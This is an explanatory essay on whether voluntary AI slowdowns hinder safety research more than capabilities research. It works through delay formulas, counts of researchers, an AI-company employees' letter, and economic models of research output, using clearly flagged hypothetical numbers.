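# How Voluntary AI Slowdowns Affect Capabilities and Safety Research

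## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Voluntary restraint in artificial intelligence means delaying or declining work that makes AI systems more capable when no law requires it. For example, an engineer may turn down a job at an AI company, a company may put off training its next model, or several companies may agree to wait together. People who do this usually fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, and hope that slower progress will leave more time to prevent one. But people who worry about AI are often the ones who research how to make it safe, or who hire and fund those researchers. Restraint may therefore slow safety research as well as capabilities work, and it isn't obvious which it slows more.

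In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, asked everyone who advances the most capable systems for its own sake to stop. He thinks humanity should build very powerful AI eventually, once it understands what it is doing, and that stopping now gives it more time to reach that understanding.

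*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues the opposite. ("Timelines" is the field's word for how soon very capable AI will arrive.) It says that when worried people stay out of AI, their absence slows AI only a little and harms safety research by more than the slowdown helps. Soares's claim and the post's could both be right about the direction of the effects they describe, but they differ on the size.

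Voluntary AI slowdowns are still debated. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that people inside the AI companies, who also have the strongest incentives to keep racing, are now calling for a slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes a letter whose signatories describe intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

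### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research makes AI systems more able. It consists of training new models, finding better algorithms and doing the engineering that both depend on. Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing for dangerous behaviour. Some definitions are broader. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) covers misuse by people as well as misaligned systems, so its plan includes computer security, access restrictions and monitoring.

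It is not always clear whether a job counts as capabilities work. In the comments on Soares's request, a job-seeker asked about front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure work at a company some way behind the leaders, and a post at a hedge fund that invests in AI. Someone answered that building products on existing models is fine, but that nobody should do front-end or infrastructure work for a company that is advancing capabilities. By that standard, even people who never work on training algorithms can be doing capabilities work. The standard is defensible, since a company without infrastructure engineers would train its models more slowly, but the number of "capabilities researchers" then depends a good deal on the definition used.

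Research is harder to sort into capabilities and safety. Soares addressed his request to people who directly and deliberately advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. He exempted alignment researchers who sometimes advance it as a side effect. One commenter replied that the two kinds of work cannot be cleanly separated, because an interpretability tool, which shows what a model computes internally, helps people check the model for danger and also helps engineers debug it and build a better one. Another commenter asked for a single leading advance that interpretability had decisively shaped. This second commenter said researchers can separate the two kinds of work by applying a safety technique, measuring the model's general performance and its safety score, and seeing which improves.

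The example given in reply was Hyena Hierarchy, a model design that might let AI systems handle much longer texts. Its paper cites interpretability research, including some from the AI company Anthropic, but a citation doesn't show decisive influence, so the example is weak evidence. The measurement test is also incomplete, because it measures what a technique does to one model today but not what other engineers later learn from the publication. For an estimate, it seems best to sort work by its main aim, while remembering that some safety research will speed up capabilities a little.

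### Kinds of slowdown

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* classifies slowdowns by whom they affect. Government enforcement, meaning regulation and bans, affects everyone, or at least a large group not selected for concern about AI risk. Voluntary coordination, or a coordinated slowdown, would be an agreement between companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to halt capabilities work for a time, and only companies already worried about the risk would join. Individual withdrawal is when single people leave capabilities work, never enter it, or keep their findings to themselves. MIRI, for instance, announced in 2018 that it would by default stop disclosing most of its research, for fear of speeding up AI. The post also includes investors who avoid AI companies and programmers who drop the idea of an AI app.

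LessWrong's topic page *Slowing Down AI* groups voluntary commitments, regulation and coordinated pauses together, which hides an important difference between laws and voluntary restraint. A law slows everyone, careful or careless, whereas voluntary restraint removes only worried people from the work and leaves the field less worried, on average, than before. This is why someone can favour a legal pause and still think that individual withdrawal does harm.

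The post doesn't estimate how much withdrawal would slow AI. Its author writes that the answer depends on many assumptions and leaves readers to decide. When questioned in the comments, the author argued that withdrawal has such large downsides that it isn't worthwhile on almost any view of how valuable slower AI would be. This seems too quick. As a commenter objected, some choices speed AI up negligibly in exchange for a large gain in safety, others do the reverse, and telling them apart requires considering the size of each effect. The post also gives no numbers for the downsides it lists, which are fewer safety jobs, worse access to leading models, and less credibility with governments. The slowdown may be minor, as the post says, but the post assumes this without showing it.

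*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) had already argued that people concerned about AI dismissed the idea too easily. Grace counts three things as slowing down: reducing the general speed of progress, moving effort from riskier to less risky work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She argues that such restraint is ordinary. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s although the disease killed 500,000 people a year, and countries barely pursue human cloning even without an explicit agreement between them. She also argues that even a short delay can be worthwhile. One extra year gives eight billion person-years, of which only a small fraction needs to go to the problem, and public opinion or relations between states may shift in the meantime. She suspects that people in the debate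 habitually treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all, when the question is about finite quantities. She grants that capabilities work may train people for safety work, and that safety research may be worth more when done close to the dangerous systems, but she thinks these considerations could count for or against slowing down. She tentatively favors slowing AI in the near term. Her historical cases show that societies slow technologies down, but law and stigma did much of the slowing, so the cases are weaker evidence about what happens when only the worried insiders stop.

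The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, offers terms that help describe the dispute. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) defines a developer's capability frontier as the most powerful system it has built or released so far, and its safety range as all systems up to the most powerful one it could build or release safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range, capability restraint holds the frontier back, and risk evaluation tracks where both are. In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith explains that safety progress takes time, even if AI systems come to do most of the research, and that restraint provides that time. He also distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from restraint that requires several, though his lone actor is typically a company or a country,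 not a person. A company with a lead can "burn" it by using its head start for safety work without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind. Carlsmith supports restraint but rejects the view that safety-minded people should give up technical safety work to campaign for it. In these terms, Soares wants people to stop pushing the frontier, and critics of withdrawal reply that the departures he wants may also stop the safety range from growing.

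### Counterfactuals, rates and delays

Any estimate of what restraint achieves compares the world with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the person or company acted otherwise. If an engineer resigns from an AI company, the company may hire someone nearly as good the next month. The effect of the resignation is then a month's work plus the gap between the two engineers, which is much less than everything the first engineer would have done. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who commented on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, argued more generally that if fewer worried people join the leading companies, there will still be leading companies, with a smaller share of staff who care about the risk and presumably somewhat less progress.

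In the discussion of Soares's request, one commenter roughly estimated how much safety testers might have sped up a new capability. OpenAI's published report on GPT-4 described work on the model by ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The report may have inspired the makers of AutoGPT, a program that sets a language model to work on tasks by itself. Blaming the testers for AutoGPT would ignore that other developers were already building similar things, and the commenter guessed that the testers had moved events by no more than a few weeks. This is only a guess, but it estimates the relevant quantity, which is how much the timing changed because of the testers' work. The same reasoning applies to safety research, where a researcher who loses one job may find another.

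Estimates of restraint often start with a slower rate, while the people who want restraint usually care about a delay: how much later a given level of capability arrives. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. Let H be the number of months the path to that level would have taken, and let d be the fraction by which progress slows. Each calendar month now yields only 1 − d months' worth of the old progress, so the whole path takes H/(1 − d) months. Subtracting the original H leaves

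delay = H × d/(1 − d).

If progress runs 10 percent slower on work that would otherwise take 24 months, the delay is 24 × 0.1/0.9, or about 2.7 months. Taking 10 percent of 24 gives 2.4 months, which is slightly too low because the extra months also run at the slower pace. This correction hardly matters for small slowdowns but makes up most of the delay for large ones.

| Slowdown in the rate | Delay on a 24-month path |
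|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.24 months (about a week) |
| 5 percent | 1.3 months |
| 10 percent | 2.7 months |
| 20 percent | 6 months |
| 50 percent | 24 months |

The delay depends just as much on the length of the path. The same 10 percent slowdown along a ten-year path gives a delay of 13 months, so someone who expects very powerful AI soon should expect less delay from the same restraint than someone who thinks it is far off.

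The formula assumes that the slowdown lasts for the whole period. If work runs 10 percent slower for one year and then returns to its old speed, the delay is a tenth of that year, or 1.2 months. A three-month halt followed by normal work delays everything by three months. If researchers work faster after the restraint ends than they otherwise would have, they make up some of the delay.

Michael Aird (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, gives the three reasons in his title why someone might want a major advance to come in 50 years rather than 5. A lower rate of progress makes change more gradual. A halt followed by work at the old speed delays the change without making it more gradual. The comparison between capabilities research and safety research mostly concerns ordering, meaning whether enough safety research is done before the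 dangerous capability arrives. If restraint slows both kinds of research by the same fraction, the capability arrives later, but with the same amount of safety research done as there would have been without the slowdown.

### A hypothetical example

Nobody has good figures for most of these quantities, so a made-up example helps show the arithmetic. In this example, there are 10,000 capabilities researchers, including 1,000 "concerned capabilities researchers" who fear a catastrophe from AI and are ready to stop their work. Another 1,000 people do safety research, and 300 of them would lose their jobs if the concerned capabilities researchers left, perhaps because their employers would shrink or lose interest in safety. At its present pace, capabilities research would take 24 months to reach a given level of capability.

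These are invented numbers. No survey stands behind them, and they are round only to keep the sums easy.

If a tenth of the capabilities researchers leave, we need an argument to show that progress slows by a tenth, and another to show that this delays the new level of capability by 2.7 months. The 1,000 who leave may have been doing much more or much less than a tenth of the work, and other people may take their places. Safety research gives up 30 percent of its jobs in return, but some of the 300 safety researchers may continue their work elsewhere.

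## Counting people: how headcount estimates work

The simplest way to estimate the effect of restraint is to count the people doing each kind of research and work out what fraction would stop. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt did this in a LessWrong discussion of a post that asked people to stop publishing AI research. The worry behind the post was that published safety research also helps companies build more capable systems. Someone defending the post wrote that not publishing would help as long as safety researchers' ideas were reasonably good, even if they weren't unusually good.

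### Greenblatt's argument

Greenblatt replied that more than ten times as many people were trying to improve capabilities as were trying to improve safety. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities work full time, and was as able as the people already doing it, capabilities research would speed up by less than 10 percent. Safety papers that help capabilities researchers by accident presumably help them less than that, so a publishing stop would slow capabilities by less than 10 percent. But safety researchers also learn from each other's papers, and if the stop halved their speed, it would slow safety research far more than capabilities research. Greenblatt concluded that publishing less is very hard to justify if safety researchers are few and aren't much better at capabilities work than the specialists.

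Comparing the two percentages makes sense if the aim is to get enough safety research done before a dangerous capability arrives. As before, slowing capabilities research by a fraction d makes the capability take 1/(1 − d) times as long to arrive. If safety research slows by a fraction s, it runs at 1 − s of its old speed. So the safety research finished by the time the capability arrives is

(1 − s)/(1 − d)

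of what it would have been. With Greenblatt's figures this is at most 0.5/0.9, or about 56 percent. The capability arrives later, but with little more than half the safety research done. Someone who wants the extra time for other reasons, such as letting laws or public opinion change, might still accept that.

The argument depends heavily on the 50 percent figure, which is only a supposition. If safety researchers could share their work privately and lost only 5 percent of their speed, knowing that capabilities research slowed by at most 10 percent wouldn't tell us which slowed more, because the true capabilities slowdown could be above or below 5 percent. So the argument is strong against a general publishing stop but much weaker against withholding a few findings that would be especially useful to capabilities researchers.

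One commenter in the thread also objected to the assumption of equal ability, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The commenter thought RLHF came from safety research and let OpenAI turn odd text predictors into a generally useful product. Greenblatt doubted the example. He agreed that safety researchers could speed AI up substantially if they made advances that others wouldn't have made and that beat the work of people aiming directly at profit and capability, but he didn't think this was the case. If the commenter is right about RLHF, a small group contributed far more to capabilities than its share of the headcount and the ceiling doesn't hold, which is a reason to weight researchers unequally.

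Another participant objected to this style of argument in general, writing that estimates built from multipliers and percentages treat the situation as a black box and often throw away information people already have. The commenter didn't say which information Greenblatt had thrown away, so the objection is hard to assess. The calculation does ignore who invented what and which papers engineers read, but a crude calculation at least makes it easy to say where a neglected fact belongs. Accounting for RLHF, for instance, would raise the 10 percent figure.

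### Who is supposed to stop

Greenblatt added that people interested in safety may well have sped AI up substantially in the past, but by doing capabilities research directly. His arithmetic covers safety researchers, not capabilities researchers who are concerned about AI. Debates about restraint often treat these two groups as one, along with everyone else who voices concern about AI, many of whom have no intention of stopping anything.

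In the hypothetical example, the effect of a withdrawal depends heavily on which group stops work. If the 1,000 safety researchers stopped, safety research would end, while capabilities research would keep all 10,000 of its people, though it might miss some useful findings. If the 1,000 concerned capabilities researchers stopped instead, capabilities research would lose 10 percent of its people, and safety research would lose 30 percent because 300 safety jobs depend on those who left. If another 2,000 capabilities researchers said publicly that AI is dangerous but kept working, the loss to capabilities would still be 10 percent. Someone who counted everyone who voiced concern would put that loss at 30 percent, the same as the loss to safety, and would wrongly conclude that withdrawal does not harm the balance between the two.

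For the same reason, Greenblatt's ceiling doesn't answer Soares, who exempted alignment researchers from his request. Answering him requires knowing how many capabilities researchers would stop and how many safety researchers would lose their jobs as a result.

### How many researchers there are

The most detailed count of safety researchers is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research (two half-time researchers make one) and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications for about 70 technical organisations, then made what they call an intuitive guess for each. The guesses were 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. The largest technical entry, with 50, is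 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models.

Several readers thought the company figures were too low, and one put Google DeepMind's safety team above 40. The author had included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and conceded that many other employees may do some safety work. Another reader noticed that the author had revised all the figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current total might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The non-technical count may be too high. The list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee there commented that perhaps a quarter of them, at a guess, worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

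In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson reported a broader count of company staff in a column that Mint also ran, as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies had declined to give her numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. It found 373 people doing safety-related work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The definition was generous, covering computer security, protecting users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even outsiders paid for reporting bugs. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic, about three times the 40 in the field survey, but Anthropic said this was still materially too low because safety work runs through all its key teams.

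Counting papers gives much larger numbers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that safety papers at the AI venues it covers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of accepted papers) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, of which 2,874 were purely about safety. The 6,442 papers have 20,690 authors, but that count includes anyone who co-wrote a single paper, so it is a poor measure of how many people do safety research for a living.

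Capabilities researchers are harder to count, and the available figures mostly cover whole companies. LinkedIn listed 26,259 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, according to figures that Mowshowitz quotes. That is more than twice Glass.ai's total for four companies a few months earlier. The companies had been hiring, but much of the gap probably comes from differences in how staff were counted. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* notes that market research firms often give higher staff numbers than the media reports used by Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of AI companies. Epoch AI warns against comparing its figures for OpenAI and Google DeepMind too closely, since OpenAI's count includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may work outside the AI division.

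Most people at these companies may not be researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up only 12 percent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31 and 28 percent. Research is probably a larger share of existing staff, because job postings show only whom a company wants to hire, and the sales share of postings had risen steeply within a year. The research category also leaves out many engineers whose work makes models more capable.

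It isn't clear whether safety or capabilities research is growing faster. The field survey found that technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year, and a commenter compared this with an apparent 30 to 40 percent in capabilities. If both rates lasted, a ten-to-one ratio of capabilities to safety staff would rise to between 14 and 21 to one in five years. But the 21 percent is probably too low, because the survey's model assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, which inflates the headcounts for early years. The author's totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 26 percent a year. Safety's share of papers also rose about thirteenfold over five years, perhaps because machine learning researchers elsewhere began writing safety papers without joining an organisation on the survey's list.

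Along with the sources above, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) can help estimate the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers. It counts papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Safety and reliability accounted for 438 of 3,140 academic papers and 255 of 1,272 corporate ones. The table below treats everything else as capabilities work, which is too broad, and its last column recalculates Greenblatt's ceiling for each ratio.

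| Counted as capabilities | Counted as safety | Ratio | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other papers at AI venues, 2025 | 1,282 papers | 15 to 1 | 7 percent |
| Other academic papers on generative AI | 438 papers | 6 to 1 | 16 percent |
| Other corporate papers on generative AI | 255 papers | 4 to 1 | 25 percent |
| All other staff at four frontier companies | 373 people | 28 to 1 | 4 percent |
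| Other research staff at Anthropic | 119 people | 5 to 1 | 22 percent |

The last row is the least reliable. It applies the 12 percent from job advertisements to Anthropic's 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, which gives about 670 research staff, and subtracts Glass.ai's 119. The corporate papers probably overstate safety's share of companies' work, because companies publish little about how they build their best models.

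Narrowing the definition from all of machine learning to the frontier companies can thus lower the ratio from 15 to 4 or raise it to 28, depending on whether one counts papers or employees. Greenblatt's "more than ten times" is plausible, but not on every definition. His conclusion holds even at four to one, where the ceiling is 25 percent, only half of the supposed loss to safety research. If a publishing stop reduced safety research by 10 percent instead of 50, his conclusion would depend on the definition.

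### How many of them would stop

Nobody seems to have counted the capabilities researchers who would give up their work. The most tempting substitute for a count is *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 28, 2026, which Mowshowitz quotes. In it, the employees say that society may need the option to buy time, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for setting the pace of automated AI development.

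The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Of the total, 533 worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, described the letter a few days later. Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, divided early signatory counts by LinkedIn staff numbers and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI, 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind and 4 percent for the three together. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, since the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business.

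A headcount estimate should not treat that 4 percent as the share who would stop. The letter calls for preparations that would make a slowdown possible if one is ever needed. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it doesn't call for a stop or a pause. Mowshowitz, who endorses it, thinks this wording is why so many people could sign. Soares called the letter decent by 2024 standards but thought it understated the danger.

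The competitive pressure that the letter describes also gives its signatories a reason to keep working. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each party does better by not cooperating. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and an Anthropic engineer wrote that stopping can't work unless everyone does it. People who think this may strongly support a coordinated slowdown but see no point in resigning.

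Some signatories don't want a slowdown now. One at OpenAI said he isn't in favor of stopping. One at Anthropic wrote that the current pace isn't yet dangerous, and another that slowing down should mean moving effort into safety research, not doing less research. Others are much more worried. David Clyde works at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that he feels quite afraid of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. He is one of the clearest examples on the list of a concerned capabilities researcher, yet he asks for negotiations in his comment and doesn't mention leaving.

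The list also combines groups that an estimate has to separate. It includes heads of alignment teams, whose departure would directly harm safety research, as well as recruiters, salespeople and a labor economist. Many entries give only an employer, so readers can't reliably sort the signatories by role. Some people who would stop may also not have signed, and Mowshowitz notes that xAI is conspicuously missing. The number of concerned capabilities researchers could therefore be higher or lower than the number of signatures. A better estimate would need a survey that asked capabilities researchers what they would do if their employer went ahead with its next model and nobody else stopped.

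### The example by headcount

The headcount method assumes that research slows in proportion to the people lost. In the example, losing 10 percent of capabilities researchers and 30 percent of safety researchers would slow the two fields by the same percentages. The assumption is doubtful, because an extra researcher usually adds less in a large field than in a small one, but it gives a starting point.

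On that assumption, the new capability takes 26.7 months to arrive instead of 24. Without the withdrawal, 1,000 safety researchers would have done 24,000 person-months of work before it arrived. With the withdrawal, 700 researchers do about 18,700, or 78 percent as much, despite having an extra 2.7 months. Safety research would be no worse off when the capability arrives only if the withdrawal eliminated no more than 100 safety jobs.

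The result depends on who counts as a capabilities researcher. Suppose the 10,000 are people who work on large AI models anywhere. A wider definition might include everyone in machine learning, say 100,000 people, and none of the additional 90,000 might be willing to leave. A narrower definition might include only people at the frontier companies, who might be 4,000 of the 10,000 and 800 of the 1,000 who leave. These numbers are invented too.

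| Definition | Who leaves | Loss to capabilities | Delay | Safety work done by arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of machine learning | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1 percent | 0.24 months | 71 percent |
| Large AI models | 1,000 of 10,000 | 10 percent | 2.7 months | 78 percent |
| Frontier companies | 800 of 4,000 | 20 percent | 6 months | 88 percent |

In every row, the same thousand people leave and the same 300 safety researchers lose their jobs. But the percentage loss for safety research is 30 times that for capabilities research in the top row and only one and a half times in the bottom row. Critics of withdrawal will be drawn to the wide definition and supporters to the narrow one.

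Anyone who narrows the count of capabilities researchers should consider narrowing the count of safety researchers too. If only 400 of the 1,000 safety researchers work at frontier companies, and all 300 lost jobs are among them, those companies lose 75 percent of their safety researchers. Under this narrow definition, withdrawal looks worse than in any row of the table. The narrow definition is right if the next advance will come almost entirely from a few companies, but a wider one is more accurate if those companies depend heavily on ideas from universities and smaller firms.

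## From people to research output

Instead of assuming that research slows in proportion to the people lost, economists usually work with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A simple one for AI research is

speed = k × L^a × C^b

where L is the number of researchers, C is the compute they have for experiments, and k is a constant that covers everything else. The exponents a and b are research elasticities. If a is 0.4, then 1 percent more researchers with the same compute speed research up by about 0.4 percent. When a fraction x of the researchers leaves and the compute stays, speed falls to (1 − x)^a of what it was. Losing 10 percent of the researchers therefore slows research by 10 percent if a is 1, by 5.1 percent if a is 0.5, and not at all if a is 0.

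One reason to expect a to be below 1 is that researchers duplicate each other's work, especially when rival companies keep their results secret. When a researcher leaves, others will still find some of what that person would have found. Researchers also share compute. If 1,000 of 10,000 people leave, the other 9,000 have 11 percent more compute each and can run experiments that were waiting for chips.

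Some work also has to happen in sequence. Training runs can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), and a team can't get the results sooner by hiring more people. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this limit bounded parallelizability and treats it as a separate quantity that forecasts of AI progress need to include.

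### Estimates of the exponents

Most estimates start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI research it reads

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capability, so doubling A halves the compute required. The left-hand side is the pace at which A improves. E is research effort, which combines people and compute. λ measures how strongly the pace responds to effort, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If people account for a share s of effort, the exponent a on researchers is λ × s.

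Economists infer s from spending. A company that wants the most progress for its money buys chips and hires researchers until an extra dollar spent on either brings the same progress. At that point each input's elasticity equals its share of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research spending, which leaves 25 to 41 percent for people. Neither figure comes from a company's research accounts. If companies misjudge how much chips and people contribute to progress, the shares reflect only what the companies believe.

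Estimating λ is harder. Ho and Whitfill fitted the model to computer vision, reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for effort and earlier estimates of software progress as the output. Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They focus mostly on the ratio λ/β because, if AI systems did all the research and nothing else held them back, progress would accelerate whenever the ratio was above 1. The central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 percent intervals for the three fields range from 0.38 to 3.2.

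A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean that doubling the effort makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but some of the work will be duplicated, so progress should be less than twice as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly in the same years, so the estimate may include gains that came from extra chips rather than from software research.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that avoids counting papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. With compute weighted twice as heavily as staff, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled each year. That puts λ/β just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues get a ratio of 1 from similar figures. If β is about 1, then λ is too, and because staff get a third of the weight, the exponent on researchers is about a third. This method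 leaves out academic research that OpenAI used, but it measures a company at the frontier.

Other modellers assume a smaller effect. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses an exponent of 0.4 on software research spending in one calculation and 0.14 in another. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat compute as the only input, partly because they find this plausible and partly because it simplifies their model. The table shows the effect of losing 10 percent of researchers under each of these assumptions.

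| Assumption | Exponent on researchers | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Only compute matters | 0 | none |
| λ of 0.4, people a third of effort | 0.13 | 1.4 percent |
| λ of 1, people 25 to 41 percent of effort | 0.25 to 0.41 | 2.6 to 4.2 percent |
| λ of 1.40, people a third of effort | 0.47 | 4.8 percent |
| λ of 1.40, only people matter | 1.40 | 13.7 percent |

The middle row seems the most reasonable. The bottom row leaves out compute, and the top row implies that a company could lay off most of its researchers without slowing down, even though these companies pay researchers very well.

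### When compute cannot replace people

The Cobb-Douglas formula, with its fixed exponents, assumes that compute can make up for missing researchers to a moderate degree. In reality, compute might make up for them easily or hardly at all. A team with plenty of compute can try many versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which will work, but someone still has to come up with the idea, and good ideas still need testing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which companies raise their compute per researcher when researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, research needs them in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers.

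Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of research compute, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They checked how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

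Next they assumed that researchers need experiments almost as large as the company's biggest training runs, so each experiment gets more expensive as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are informative about large models.

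Whitfill and Wu's weakest input is research compute. They took one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90 percent of research and development compute went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does not harm the method if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed a lot, the result for large experiments could be badly wrong, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

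The dispute matters little, though, if 10 percent of researchers withdraw. The table below is for a hypothetical field in which people and compute now have equal weight. Compute stays fixed and only the number of researchers changes.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 percent fewer researchers | 90 percent fewer | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 5.1 percent slower | 54 percent slower | no limit |
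| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 5.1 percent slower | 68 percent slower | no limit |
| 0.83 | 5.2 percent slower | 72 percent slower | 32 times as fast |
| 0.2 | 5.7 percent slower | 88 percent slower | 1.2 times as fast |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a case in Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* in which unlimited superhuman AI researchers speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Poor substitution makes a large difference when the workforce changes enormously, so it comes up mostly in debates about automated research.

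The starting weights matter much more for a 10 percent loss. If compute and people are strong complements, losing 10 percent of the researchers barely reduces research output when chips are so scarce that researchers queue for them, but reduces it by the full 10 percent when researchers are so scarce that chips stand idle. Companies that buy chips and hire people at the same time are presumably somewhere in between.

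### What counts as output

Papers are the easiest research output to count, but a paper that reports a tiny gain counts as much as the one that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Companies also keep much of their best work secret. A count of language papers also misses some of the research behind language models because it leaves out ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill note that transformers commonly use residual connections, an idea that owes a lot to computer vision. Counting citations gives important papers more weight, but citations take years to accumulate and don't cover unpublished work.

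Algorithmic efficiency is more useful for estimating the effect of restraint, because it measures what research achieves with a given amount of compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for newer systems vary more. Cunningham and colleagues list one of threefold a year for pretraining and one of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model, the latter from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

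Some of this variation arises because the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the model, so a single yearly rate may not exist. Measuring efficiency at an old task also misses abilities that no earlier system had, and it can include gains from better training data that have little to do with algorithms.

The measure works best on narrow tasks. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, the non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, estimated that each 1 percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, and that most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Even so, a list of successful improvements is a poor guide to what a departing researcher was doing, because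 it omits the failed ideas that somebody had to rule out.

Benchmark indices, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, combine scores on many tests and so capture new abilities better, but they also rise when a company just buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues find that the index rises by about 6.5 points when the natural logarithm of training compute rises by 1. A company that trained with ten times the compute and the same methods would therefore gain about 15 points without any research.

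Of these measures, safety research has only papers and citations, and the almost fortyfold rise in safety papers doesn't show how much safer AI has become. The research aims to prevent catastrophe, but a year without one is weak evidence that it worked, because AI systems may not yet have been able to cause one. Tests for bad behaviour give numbers, but a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. In Carlsmith's terms, the ideal measure would be how far research has widened the safety range, but nobody can measure that directly.

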